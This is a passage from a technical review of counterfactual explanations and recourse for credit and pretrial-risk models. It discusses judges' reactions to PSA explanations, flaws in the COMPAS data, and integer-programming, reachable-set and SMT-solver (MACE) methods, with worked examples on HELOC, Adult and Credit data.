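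Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause. Judges often reason counterfactually about what someone did in the case at hand, for instance when they ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently. The study's counterfactuals were unfamiliar because they changed the defendant's past in order to describe the tool. This explanation is plausible, but the survey itself may also be a cause. It showed judges "new information" about a case and asked them to decide again, as they would if the facts of the case had changed.

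### What eight judges can show

The eight judges weren't a random sample, since the researchers approached judges directly and through other participants. If they had been, the fact that all eight misread the explanations at first would let us say with 95% confidence that at least 69% of judges would do the same. By the same calculation, up to 31% of judges might change a decision because of the explanations, even though none of the eight did. The evidence of confusion is therefore much stronger than the evidence that counterfactuals never affect decisions. The survey also included pairs of defendants who differed only in name and race, but eight judges are far too few to measure bias.

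An unchanged decision is also hard to interpret. Several judges said they relied mainly on the charge and the facts and gave the scores little weight, and one never looked at the recommendations in court. Explaining the recommendation can do little to change such a judge's decision. But judges may underestimate the tool's influence. One reported following the recommendation when it was close to their own view, and another believed that judges had been asked to defer to it. In fact, judges had been told in training that they kept their discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. A better test would be to plant an error in the record and see whether counterfactuals help judges notice that the recommendation depends on it. Yacoby and colleagues call for larger experiments, with other officials as well as judges.

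The scores confused at least one judge, who objected that a young defendant with no record had a new-arrest score of 2 when he faced only one charge. The judge seems to have read the score as a count of charges. Anyone aged 22 or younger gets two points, which give a score of 2. The published point table would have cleared this up, but the counterfactuals would not. They cover only changes that alter the recommendation, and a first-time defendant with these scores already gets the mildest one.

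### Explanations for checking and contesting

Unlike a refused borrower, who can pay off a loan and apply again, no defendant at a pretrial hearing can change any of the nine facts, because the PSA fixes them as of the arrest. Telling the defendant in the example that he would have got option B without a pending charge is therefore useless as advice. Some loan applicants also have no recourse, and a later section describes how to detect them.

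It may still be useful to his lawyer, because each counterfactual shows which entries in the record are worth disputing. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), for example, staff should not count an expunged conviction or a hearing that the defendant missed because he was in jail. Staff may also find two birth dates for the same person, and the manual gives the example of someone who is either 21 or 31. For the defendant with the suspended licence, that age difference would decide between D and F.

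Other entries follow the rules but can still be disputed. A missed hearing counts even if the defendant says he was in hospital, or if no record shows that he received the summons. If a court schedules two of his cases for the same hour and he doesn't attend, staff count two failures to appear. So the defendant in the example might get D if the hearing he missed was for one case and E if it was for two. The manual lets staff tell the judge about a hospital stay but not remove the points. A counterfactual also shows the judge that the tool would have recommended C without the missed date.

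If a lawyer showed that a defendant had been through treatment since missing a hearing years ago, the judge who was willing to use counterfactuals would want to know what the recommendation would be without the missed hearing. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges query the tool about one specific change instead of giving them a list. This seems a better design because the question starts from a fact about the actual defendant, rather than from changes no one in the courtroom has asked about.

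Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), every report must show the person's scores and their result on each of the nine facts. With this report from the court, the point table and the local matrix, a lawyer can work out the counterfactuals in a few minutes.

But even a perfect explanation of the recommendation doesn't explain why a defendant was detained. A lender's counterfactual can cover the whole system, including the cutoff, because software makes the decision. In court, a judge makes the final decision, and nobody can test how that judge would have ruled on an altered record. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges may depart from a tool's predictions more often for black defendants than for white ones. A defendant who wants to contest his detention therefore also needs the judge's reasons.

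### The COMPAS data and why they are a poor stand-in for bail

Papers on counterfactual methods usually study bail using the COMPAS data, with no judges involved. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the scores from Broward County through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica chose the county because it is large, uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The full file gives the age, sex, race, criminal history, current charge and COMPAS score (from 1 to 10) of 11,757 pretrial defendants, plus later arrests, which ProPublica added from public records. Most researchers use a smaller file of 7,214 people, made for studying arrests within two years.

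That smaller file contains a mistake. ProPublica collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped these people unless they were re-arrested. This left 998 extra people in the file and raised the two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. If the extra people resemble the other re-arrested defendants, a model trained on this file will give a 50% risk to someone whose risk should be about 41%. With a cutoff at 50%, some people would then receive counterfactuals for a "high-risk" label they should not have had.

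Correcting the file would not answer Bao and colleagues' objections. American courts accept few grounds for pretrial detention, mainly preventing flight and violent crime. But the COMPAS label records any new arrest within two years, including arrests after the original case has closed, when the person is no longer awaiting trial. Arrests also depend on where police patrol. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans who thought three past arrests suggested only that a black man had lived in the city, but that a white man was really bad news. A counterfactual with "two fewer prior arrests" has the same distance for both men, though it means something different for each.

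The COMPAS survey has over 130 questions, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that the public data lack several of the risk factors behind the score. The data also do not clearly show whether a defendant was detained or released. A counterfactual computed from them therefore explains a model that the researcher trained to predict arrests, rather than the commercial score or a judge's decision.

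Bao and colleagues conclude that such datasets make poor benchmarks, but researchers still use them, for example in the case study of *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but reports COMPAS results anyway, only as a technical comparison with an earlier method. That is a reasonable defence for work on search algorithms, including the logic solver in a later section, because whether one algorithm finds a nearer counterfactual than another for a given model doesn't depend on what the label means. But results on these data can't establish whether the counterfactual would be useful at a bail hearing, since that does depend on the label's meaning.

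## Home-equity credit data, where gradient search fails and integer programming works

The gradient search described in the first section changes every feature by tiny amounts, so it can stop at a record no applicant could have. The invented lender's applicant earns 30,000, has three open loans and works for herself. Suppose the search stops at an income of 32,000, 1.6 loans, and a job that is 0.4 salaried and 0.6 self-employed. The score is 3.2 − 1.6 + 0.4 − 2 = 0, enough for approval. But nobody can have 1.6 loans, so someone has to round the answer before giving it to her. Rounding gives two loans and self-employment, the score becomes 3.2 − 2 + 0 − 2 = −0.8, and the lender refuses her again.

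Other ways of rounding get her approved but require unnecessary changes. Rounding to one loan gives her a score of 0.2, but she would have to close two loans and earn 2,000 more, when closing the two loans is enough. Rounding to two loans and a salaried job also gives her 0.2, but requires a new job she doesn't need. Two discrete features can be rounded in four ways, and 20 in about a million.

The lender's formula is linear, so the gradient describes it exactly. Gradient search fails because valid records are isolated points, and the gradient contains no information about where they are.

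### Repairs to gradient search

A common fix is to add a penalty for illegal values to the objective. For a one-hot category, the penalty usually applies when the entries don't add up to 1, so it doesn't apply to a record that is 0.4 salaried and 0.6 self-employed. A penalty that is zero only at whole numbers would rule this record out, but it would also create a local minimum near every whole number, so a search that starts at three loans would tend to stay there.

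Projection moves the record to the closest legal one. If the search projects only at the end, it produces the refused record above. Projecting after every step may keep the search at its starting point, because when a step changes 3 loans to 2.8, projection rounds the value back to 3.

With soft categories, the search stores a category as positive proportions that add up to 1, and gradually sharpens them until one is close to 1. This prevents values such as "salaried = 2", but for most of the search, the model scores mixtures of jobs that never occur in its training data. Once the proportions are nearly 0 or 1, small adjustments barely change them, so the search can hardly switch to another category.

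*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) describes DiCE, a program that combines a penalty with a final projection. DiCE scales every feature to between 0 and 1, treats one-hot entries as real numbers, and heavily penalises categorical features whose entries don't add up to 1. At the end, it picks the largest entry in each categorical feature. It searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards differences between them. Afterwards, it undoes small changes to numeric features as long as the new decision holds.

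In tests on 500 people from each of four datasets, including German Credit and COMPAS, nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid, although the loan example suggests that rounding should have made more of them invalid. DiCE probably avoids this by searching past the threshold. With a cutoff of 50%, its penalty for missing the desired decision disappears only when the model's probability reaches about 73%. If the search for our applicant had a target score of 1 instead of 0, it might stop at an income of 42,000 with the same 1.6 loans and mixed job. Rounding would then leave her at 4.2 − 2 + 0 − 2 = 0.2, which is an approval, but she would be told to earn 42,000 when 40,000 and two loans would be enough. A margin like this makes answers valid by moving them further from the applicant's current situation, and it fails whenever rounding lowers the score by more than the margin.

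### A field that holds either a number or a code

In HELOC, the home-equity credit data, the field for months since the last missed payment holds either a number of months or one of three codes. The code −7 means that the condition, here a missed payment, never occurred. The code −8 means that there are no usable accounts or inquiries, and −9 means that there is no credit-bureau record. A search that treats these codes as numbers would put someone who has never missed a payment eight months away from someone who missed one last month. It could also return a meaningless value such as −2 months.

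Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, replaced the gradient search with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method is for linear models, which many lenders use. Russell represents each field that can hold either a number or a code as one numeric entry plus a yes/no entry for each code. If the field holds a code, the numeric entry takes a placeholder value. This turns the 23 features in the home-equity (HELOC) data into 56 entries. A search that could change these entries freely might switch on all of a field's codes at once, so the program needs rules to prevent such combinations.

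For one field, let L and U be the lowest and highest ordinary numbers, F the placeholder and c the numeric entry. Let d₀ be 1 if the field holds a number, and let d₇, d₈ and d₉ be 1 if it holds the matching code. Finally, let l and u be the amounts by which c lies below or above F. The rules are:

- d₀ + d₇ + d₈ + d₉ = 1
- c = F − l + u
- 0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L) · d₀
- 0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F) · d₀
- every d is 0 or 1

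The first rule puts the field in exactly one state. If it holds a number, d₀ is 1, and l and u can move c anywhere from L to U. If it holds a code, d₀ is 0, which forces l and u to 0 and leaves c at the placeholder. (The paper prints L − F in the third rule, evidently a slip, since that bound would be negative.)

If someone's last missed payment was 3 months ago, in a field that runs from 0 to 80, Russell sets F to that person's value, 3. Changing the field to 15 months gives d₀ = 1 and u = 12. Changing it to "never missed a payment" gives d₇ = 1 and leaves c at 3, so the placeholder adds nothing to the distance.

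The first four rules, with the d's allowed to take any value from 0 to 1, define a region that Russell calls the mixed polytope. All its corners are legal records, and a linear objective always has a best point at a corner, so these rules would be enough if the changed record did not also have to reach the lender's threshold. That requirement cuts through the region and creates new corners. At some of these, a field is part number and part code, so the whole-number rule is needed to exclude them.

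Solvers usually enforce whole numbers by a method called branch and bound. Suppose our applicant earned 36,000, for a score of −1.4, and suppose loan counts had a range of 20, so that closing a loan added 0.05 to the distance. If fractions were allowed, the best answer would be to close 1.4 loans, at a distance of 0.07. No legal answer can be nearer than that. The solver then splits the problem into two cases:

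- If she closes at most one loan, the best answer is to close one and earn 4,000 more, at a distance of 0.09.
- If she closes at least two, the best answer is to close exactly two, at a distance of 0.10.

Closing one loan and earning 4,000 more is the nearest counterfactual, which the solver proved without checking every possible record. Rounding 1.4 loans to one would have led to another refusal.

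Russell measures distance as a weighted sum of changes. The weights for numbers come from the median absolute deviation, as in Wachter and colleagues' work, and the weights for codes come from the standard deviation, which avoids dividing by zero. The program requires the score to reach or pass the threshold rather than match it exactly, because switching to a code makes the score jump. Russell estimates that Wachter and colleagues' approach, which runs a separate search for every combination of yes/no values, would take about four million searches for HELOC.

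### Several explanations, and what they look like

To get several explanations for one person, Russell bans part of each answer and solves the program again. If an answer switched a field to a code, the next one can't use that code in that field, though it can use another. If an answer changed one number to another, the next one must keep the original number or switch to a code. If an answer replaced a code with a number, the next one can't put a number in that field. Russell drops any ban that would leave the program without a solution, and stops when it returns the same answer twice.

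Generating several explanations for each person can expose bias that a single explanation hides. In the law-student data, Wachter and colleagues' search changed race only for black students. Russell trained a logistic regression on the same data and generated several explanations per student. For two non-black students with above-average predictions, one explanation was that their predictions would have been below average if they had been black.

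The HELOC explanations are lists of fields with their old and new values. These are some of the eight that Russell prints for one refused applicant, with the field names put into words:

| Explanation | Changes that would give a "good" score |
|---|---|
| First | Months since last missed payment: none missed, not 9. Months since last credit inquiry: 20, not 0. Percentage of revolving credit in use: no record, not 89 |
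| Third | Satisfactory accounts: 48, not 25. Inquiries in the last six months: 0, not 4. Percentage of revolving credit in use: 0, not 89 |
| Fifth | Average age of accounts in months: 352, not 37 |
| Eighth | Changes to 13 fields |

Every value is allowed in its own field, but the rules don't check fields against each other. According to the old values listed in the last explanation, 92% of this applicant's accounts have never had a missed payment, so 8% have. The first explanation keeps that figure but changes the record to "none missed", which contradicts it. The fifth explanation is consistent, but the average account would need to age by 26 years.

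Some of the explanations are much more useful. For another refused applicant, the program found that the application would succeed if an outside risk estimate were 72 rather than missing, so the applicant knows which document to get. Russell suggests showing people only the first few explanations, since the later ones are long and repeat the same large changes.

Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with Russell's program on linear models and reported that all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, while the program's validity fell as they requested more. But they divided the number of valid counterfactuals by the number requested, so a method that runs out of different counterfactuals also scores badly. On COMPAS, Russell's program never found more than four. Its low scores are probably due to missing counterfactuals rather than invalid ones, because the program accepts only records that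 reach the threshold.

### Which changes a person could make

A counterfactual can have valid feature values and still be impossible for the person to achieve. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built an integer program that considers only changes the person could make. The person's *action set* contains every combination of the changes allowed for each feature. For example, age cannot change, and "has a doctorate" can change from no to yes but not back.

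Let w_j be the model's weight on feature j, a_jk the k-th change on that feature's menu and c_jk the cost of that change. The variable v_jk is 1 if the person makes the change, and u_j is 1 if the person leaves feature j alone. The program minimises the total cost, Σ c_jk · v_jk, under these rules:

- Σ w_j · a_j ≥ −(current score), so the changes make up the shortfall
- a_j = Σ_k a_jk · v_jk, so each feature changes by the chosen amount
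- u_j + Σ_k v_jk = 1, so the person picks one option per feature
- every u and v is 0 or 1

The lender computes the costs in advance, so the costs can follow any pattern, such as a second raise costing far more than the first. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

If no combination satisfies the rules, the solver returns "infeasible", which proves that the person has no recourse. For our applicant, the program is infeasible if her only option is to take a salaried job, which adds 1 to her score when she needs 2. When the features on the menus are independent, anyone can check this by hand by adding up the best allowed change in each. This is also why a short menu is enough to test for recourse. Ustun and colleagues prove that listing a few incomes gives the same result as allowing every income in a range, provided the list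 includes both ends of the range.

The result depends on the limits set for each feature. If the lender assumes that nobody can raise their income by more than $5,000, the program will wrongly report that people lack recourse when they have it. If the lender allows a raise from $50,000 to $1 million, nearly everyone will appear to have recourse. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits combined with a cost that shows when a change is drastic. For audits, they use the largest percentile shift in any feature as the cost. A cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, for example from the 40th to the 65th percentile of income.

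An audit compared nine logistic regressions trained on the credit-default data. The models differed only in how strongly training discouraged the use of many features. Their error rates were nearly the same, but recourse varied. The models that used the most features gave everyone recourse. With stronger discouragement, some people lost it, and the median cost of recourse for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The audit traced the lost recourse to one feature, whether the person had *ever* defaulted. A lender could replace it with whether the person had defaulted recently. This is evidence that a lender can sometimes restore recourse with little loss of accuracy, and that it won't discover this by looking at accuracy alone.

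The same program can produce a list of options, which Ustun and colleagues call a *flipset*. The solver finds the smallest change that would get the applicant approved, excludes that combination of features, and solves again. One refused cardholder could have got credit by paying $790 of the last bill instead of nothing, or by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance.

Some of the options are bad advice. For a 28-year-old in another dataset, the suggested changes included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model apparently raises this person's score for a late payment, and the integer program looks for any changes that alter the prediction. Ustun and colleagues warn that an action can harm applicants if it gets them a loan without improving their ability to repay it. They suggest keeping only the actions likely to improve both the prediction and the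 ability to repay, but this requires causal evidence that the model can't provide.

The program needs a linear score. Replacing a more complicated model with a linear approximation near the applicant might still find workable changes, but an infeasible result would no longer prove anything. (The next section covers solvers that find nearest counterfactuals for non-linear models.)

### Testing every record a person can reach

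Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, separate finding a good action from proving that none exists. For the proof, they list every record that a person could reach (the *reachable set*) and run the model on each one. This requires only black-box access, so it works for any model.

Suppose our applicant can't change her income but can close one loan, take a salaried job at the same pay, or do both. That gives four possible records, including her current one. The last column shows what the scores would be if she had a past default.

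| Open loans | Job | Score, no default | Score, past default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Self-employed | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | Self-employed | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | Salaried | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | Salaried | 0 | −2 |

She has recourse if she has no default, but only by making both changes. With a default, all four records are refused, so she has no recourse.

Reachable sets in real data are harder to list because changing one feature can force changes in others. Someone who gains two years of account history also gets two years older. In HELOC, someone with at least five card accounts carrying a balance must have at least five card accounts. Kothari and colleagues write such rules into a mixed-integer program that finds the smallest possible change. They add the result to the list, forbid it, and solve again until there are no more solutions. To keep the work manageable, they divide the features into groups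 that don't affect each other, list the options within each group, and combine them. In the table above, two options for loans and two for the job give the four records.

The result is "yes" if the model approves any record on the list. If the model refuses every record, the result is "no" when the list is complete and inconclusive when it isn't. A lender can reuse the same lists for every model it considers because they depend on the features, not the model.

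A lender can sometimes confirm that an applicant has recourse without running the queries. Suppose the data contain 1,000 people who repaid, and 50 of them have records that our applicant could reach. If a model wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one of those 50, so she has recourse. Kothari and colleagues prove that this holds for any model, but the result helps only where the data contain enough people with reachable records.

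They then used the complete lists to check two other methods on HELOC, DiCE and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. The integer program handles only linear models, and they ran it with rules for each feature separately. The table also includes XGBoost and random forests, two kinds of model built from many decision trees. All figures are percentages of the applicants each model refused.

| Model | No recourse | Integer program: impossible action | DiCE: impossible action | DiCE: no action found, though one exists |
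|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 21.0 |
| XGBoost | 22.3 | – | 42.1 | 21.1 |
| Random forest | 31.3 | – | 29.5 | 19.8 |

For the logistic regression, the integer program returned no action for 14.1% of refused applicants, none of whom had recourse. Another 8.1% had no recourse but received an action anyway, so the program missed more than a third of the applicants without recourse. A further 33% had recourse but received an impossible action.

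DiCE, by contrast, returned no action for nearly everyone without recourse, but also for almost as many people who had it. Its error message, which suggests trying different parameters, is the same in both cases. For the logistic regression, 77.8% of refused applicants had recourse, but only 23.2% received an action they could take. The results for the tree models provide little evidence about gradient search, because the original DiCE needs a gradient and these models lack one. Kothari and colleagues must have used a version that works without a gradient.

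The results differ because of the rules, not because of integer programming, which Kothari and colleagues also use to build their own lists. When they gave Ustun and colleagues' program only the simplest rules, such as fixed features and whole numbers, it returned an action for 99.9% of refused applicants, but 95.5% received an impossible one. Leaving out rules usually makes recourse look easier than it is, but it can also make it look harder. On German Credit, the program found no action for 1.3% of refused applicants who did have recourse, probably because it treated age as fixed, whereas the full rules let age rise with years at an address.

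The shares without recourse could also be too low or too high. Kothari and colleagues include only rules that they consider true of everyone, so individual circumstances could leave more people without recourse. But their HELOC rules also hold the outside risk estimate fixed, though it would normally improve as a person pays off debts over several years. Some of the 22.2% may therefore have recourse that the lists don't include. The figures come from one reasonable set of rules, and a lender should test how much they change under others.

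The comparison between models is more reliable, because the rules are the same for each. On HELOC, the XGBoost model and the random forest were about equally accurate, but the share of refused applicants left without recourse was 9 percentage points higher with the random forest. A lender choosing between them would have a good reason to pick XGBoost.

### Which features would help

Reachable sets can also improve the short lists of reasons that American lenders send to rejected applicants. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) score each feature by the share of possible changes to it that would get the person approved. They consider changes to one feature at a time, including any effects those changes have on other features.

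In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve him with two loans or none but refuse him with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor is the only possible change to the guarantor feature and would get him approved, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because he can't change it. In the table for our applicant, both features score 0 even without a default, because neither change is enough alone. A person whose features all score 0 therefore either has no recourse or must change several features together.

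On HELOC, 41.0% of the applicants whom a logistic regression refused could get approved by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change several, and 22.2% had no recourse. Cheon and colleagues also tested listing the four features with the highest importance scores, using SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the person's record. In 77.3% of cases, SHAP's list contained no feature that would help, and the same was true of LIME's list in 92.7% of cases.

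These figures somewhat understate the two methods' performance, since even a perfect list would fail the 59.0% who can't get approved by changing one feature. Among those a list could help, SHAP included a useful feature for a little over half and LIME for fewer than a fifth. The same limit explains less of the failure on German Credit, where 74.2% of refused applicants could get approved by changing one feature, yet SHAP's lists of four features never included a useful one. Removing the unchangeable features from the ranking raised the share of useful lists to 34.9%, still less than half of the possible 74.2%.

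The share of people without recourse can vary widely even within one type of model. For XGBoost on HELOC, Cheon and colleagues report 53.1%, while Kothari and colleagues report 22.3%. Their figures for logistic regression and random forest match, so the two papers probably used the same rules but trained different XGBoost models. A lender therefore can't rely on a published figure for its type of model and has to audit the model it uses.

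Cheon and colleagues propose giving no explanation to people without recourse and alerting the developers or a regulator instead. An American lender couldn't do this, because the law requires reasons for every refusal. It could send the principal reasons and add that no change to the application would currently alter the result. Responsiveness scores also count every possible change equally, so a feature can score 1 and still be very hard to change. The top-ranked feature in the example doesn't help someone with no friends or family to act as guarantor.

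A list of features also omits how far and in which direction to change them. Cheon and colleagues tested an XGBoost model on a credit dataset with continuous features. Because they could not list every possible record, they sampled 500 possible changes per feature. If none of the 500 works, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of all possible changes would. One refused applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would approve this person at 66%, refuse at 55% and approve again below 50.4%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would lead to approval was a decrease of at least 581.

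The nearest counterfactual for the first applicant is a credit use of just under 67.7%, but the applicant could lower it too far and be refused again at 55%. Sampling the reachable values reveals this gap, so a lender could give the applicant the whole range that would lead to approval.

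## Exact nearest counterfactuals for income, credit and bail data with a logic solver

The integer programs in the previous section that search for a nearest counterfactual need a linear score, so they can't explain a decision tree or a neural network. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues removed this limit with MACE, a method that writes the model and the distance as one logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula containing arithmetic true. The solver either returns a counterfactual within a chosen distance or proves that there is none. MACE repeats this with different distances until it has located the nearest counterfactual almost exactly.

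### Writing a model as a formula

Suppose our invented lender replaces its score with a small decision tree. The tree refuses anyone with a past default. It approves everyone else with at most one open loan, and approves people with two or more loans only if they earn at least 45,000. MACE writes one clause for each path through the tree. It joins the conditions on a path with "and" (∧) and the paths with "or" (∨). With income in thousands and y = 1 for an approval, the formula is:

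(default = 1 ∧ y = 0)
∨ (default = 0 ∧ loans ≤ 1 ∧ y = 1)
∨ (default = 0 ∧ loans ≥ 2 ∧ income ≥ 45 ∧ y = 1)
∨ (default = 0 ∧ loans ≥ 2 ∧ income < 45 ∧ y = 0)

The formula is true exactly when y is the tree's decision. The main text of the paper joins the paths with "and", but this is evidently a slip, since the appendix uses "or". Our applicant earns 30,000, has three loans and has never defaulted, so the tree refuses her. To find counterfactuals, MACE sets y to 1. Only the two middle clauses can then be true, and any record that satisfies one of them is a counterfactual.

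Neural networks work similarly. A common building block, the ReLU unit, computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with z = loans − 2 counts the loans beyond the second. If h is its output, its formula is

(h = z ∧ z ≥ 0) ∨ (h = 0 ∧ z < 0)

MACE joins the formulas of all the units with "and". Every unit has two cases, so a network with 20 units has up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Each combination contains only linear inequalities, which are easy to solve, but the solver may have to check a great many combinations.

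Nobody has to write these formulas by hand. MACE accepts any model written as a simple program with assignments, if-statements and loops of limited length, and turns each possible run of the program into a clause. It handles the distance in the same way. If δ is the list of changes in each feature, on the 0-to-1 scale from the first section, the distance is

α‖δ‖₀ + β‖δ‖₁ + γ‖δ‖∞

The weights α, β and γ determine how much the number of changes, their sum and the largest change count. With J features, the first two norms can reach J and the third can reach 1, so the distance stays between 0 and 1 if (α + β) · J + γ = 1. (The paper prints (α + β)/J, which would allow much larger distances.)

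MACE adds plausibility rules as further clauses, which keep numbers within the range of the training data and ensure that one-hot and thermometer codes are valid. It also adds clauses such as "sex = current sex" to hold a feature fixed and "age ≥ current age" to let a feature only increase.

### Closing in on the nearest counterfactual

MACE finds the nearest counterfactual by binary search. It asks whether there is a counterfactual within a distance of 0.5, then halves the remaining interval after each answer. These are the first six calls for our applicant when the distance is the largest single change (γ = 1):

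| Distance tested | Solver's answer | Nearest counterfactual lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Found one | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Found one | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | Unsatisfiable | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | Found one | 0.125 and 0.1875 |
| 0.15625 | Found one | 0.125 and 0.15625 |
| 0.140625 | Unsatisfiable | 0.140625 and 0.15625 |

The true value is 0.15, for an income of 45,000. Ten calls narrow the interval to less than 10⁻³, and 17 calls narrow it to less than 10⁻⁵. Incomes here have a range of 100,000, so the income she is told to reach could be up to 100 more than necessary after ten calls, and up to 1 more after 17.

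The answer "unsatisfiable" is a proof, because the solver derives a contradiction from the formula rather than sampling records. In the third call, a distance of 0.125 lets her income rise to at most 42,500 and her loans fall to no fewer than two. One clause for approval requires an income of 45,000 and the other requires at most one loan. No record within that distance can satisfy either clause, so every counterfactual is more than 0.125 away. A gradient search that finds nothing nearby can't establish this lower bound, since it may have missed a counterfactual.

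As with the integer programs, the proof is only as reliable as the rules the lender writes. If the lender leaves out the distance constraint, "unsatisfiable" means that the applicant has no recourse. Kothari and colleagues recommend checking for applicants without recourse before a lender starts using a model.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, look for changes that provably work over a whole region of records. Their explanations give some features new values, keep others at their current values, and let the rest vary freely. In our example, having one open loan gets the applicant approved at any income, provided she still has no default. This helps someone whose income may change before she reapplies. It also avoids listing every nearest counterfactual, which takes a lot of computation and is sometimes impossible because there can be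 infinitely many.

### Coverage and distance in the experiments

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on the Adult, Credit and COMPAS datasets. They trained a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression and a small neural network on each, and explained 500 unfavourable predictions for each combination of dataset, model and distance. They compared MACE with three other methods. The first returns the nearest person in the data who got the other prediction. The second is Actionable Recourse, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. The third is Feature Tweaking, a method for trees and forests that the next section describes. Feature Tweaking never returned a plausible record, so Karimi and colleagues built Plausible Feature Tweaking, a version that moves the answers to legal values.

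| Method and model | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE, all models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest person in the data, all models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plausible Feature Tweaking, tree | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Plausible Feature Tweaking, forest | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Actionable Recourse, sum of changes | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Actionable Recourse, largest change | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

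The low figures for Actionable Recourse on Adult mostly result from its software. Adult has several unordered categorical features, and the program at that time had no rule to stop it from choosing two categories for the same feature. Karimi and colleagues rounded its answers afterwards, which causes problems of its own. Russell's integer program shows that such rules are easy to add, so the 18% is not evidence against integer programming.

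MACE's 100% coverage follows from its design. If the model approves at least one valid record, a solver that finishes will find a counterfactual. These tests required only valid types and ranges. Adding rules about what a person can change would rightly leave some people without a counterfactual.

MACE's counterfactuals were on average 70.2% closer than the other methods' on Adult, 75.4% closer on Credit and 21.1% closer on COMPAS. MACE minimises the same distance that the comparison uses, so its counterfactuals can't be farther away than another method's by more than the chosen accuracy. The figures therefore measure how far the other methods were from the best possible answer. For logistic regression on Adult, with distance measured as the sum of changes, MACE's answers were 93% closer than the nearest person in the data but only 5% closer than those of Actionable Recourse, in cases where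 Actionable Recourse found one. On COMPAS, MACE's answers were at most 8% closer than the nearest person in the data, probably because COMPAS has only five features, so most combinations already occur in the data.

Accuracy made a large difference on Credit. For the decision tree, again with the sum of changes, MACE's answers were 66% closer than the nearest person at an accuracy of 10⁻³ and 96% closer at 10⁻⁵. Many people must therefore have had a counterfactual less than a thousandth away. Karimi and colleagues warn that applicants may lose trust in a lender if a difference of a few dollars reverses a decision. They add that the model is at fault rather than the explanation, and that its developers would want to know about the problem.

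### Counterfactuals that change a person's age

Many of the nearest counterfactuals for the random forest on Adult changed the person's age, sometimes by making them younger. Karimi and colleagues then held age fixed and searched for new counterfactuals for the affected people.

| Distance | Changed age | Lowered age | Average increase in distance with age fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 13.2% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
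| Sum of changes | 20.4% | 7.4% | 100.3% |
| Largest single change | 84.4% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

They conclude that the forest's predictions depend strongly on age. The top two rows do prove that age affects the prediction for the people concerned. If a nearest counterfactual changes someone's age, restoring the real age would bring the record closer to the original. Doing so must therefore undo the favourable prediction, or the restored record would be a nearer counterfactual.

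This argument fails when distance is measured by the largest single change. If a counterfactual moves another feature by 0.2, it can also move age by up to 0.2 without adding to the distance, so the solver may change age even when it doesn't need to. The 84.4% therefore reflects the distance more than the forest. The 32.8% increase is better evidence, because it shows that age mattered for at least some of these people.

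A counterfactual that changes age may have equally near alternatives. When distance was measured by the number of features changed, 66 people had counterfactuals that changed their age. With age fixed, 8 of them needed to change only their occupation and 19 only their capital gains. An explanation that mentioned only age would have left out an option these 27 people might have been able to use.

### Three options for a borrower

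Karimi and colleagues illustrate MACE with "John", a borrower from the Credit data. He is married, between 40 and 59, and has "some" university education. A logistic regression predicts that he will default next month. MACE found several ways to change the prediction. After each answer, it added a clause requiring the next to differ in at least one feature. The paper prints three:

| | Latest bill | Latest payment | University degree |
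|---|---|---|---|
| John now | $370 | $40 | Some |
| Option 1 | $368 | $1,448 | Some |
| Option 2 | $0 | $1,241 | Some |
| Option 3 | $0 | $390 | Graduate |

According to the paper's text, John could also get a favourable prediction by providing proof of a graduate degree. But the third option also reduces his bill to zero and raises his payment to $390, so it doesn't show that the degree alone would be enough.

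It doesn't show that the other two changes are necessary either. MACE ran with an accuracy of 10⁻³ on a distance that averages over 14 features, so its answer can include unnecessary changes totaling up to 1.4% of one feature's range. If payments had a range of $50,000, that would be $700. A bank could check whether the other two changes are necessary by testing the record with only the degree changed. Documents help only if John already has the degree, since otherwise this option would take years.

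The payments may also be inconsistent. John's full record gives $60 as his largest payment in the past six months, and the table shows no change to that figure. If it stayed the same, all three options describe someone whose latest payment is several times larger than his largest. MACE could easily prevent this with a clause requiring that the latest payment not exceed the largest, but someone has to think of adding it.

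### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

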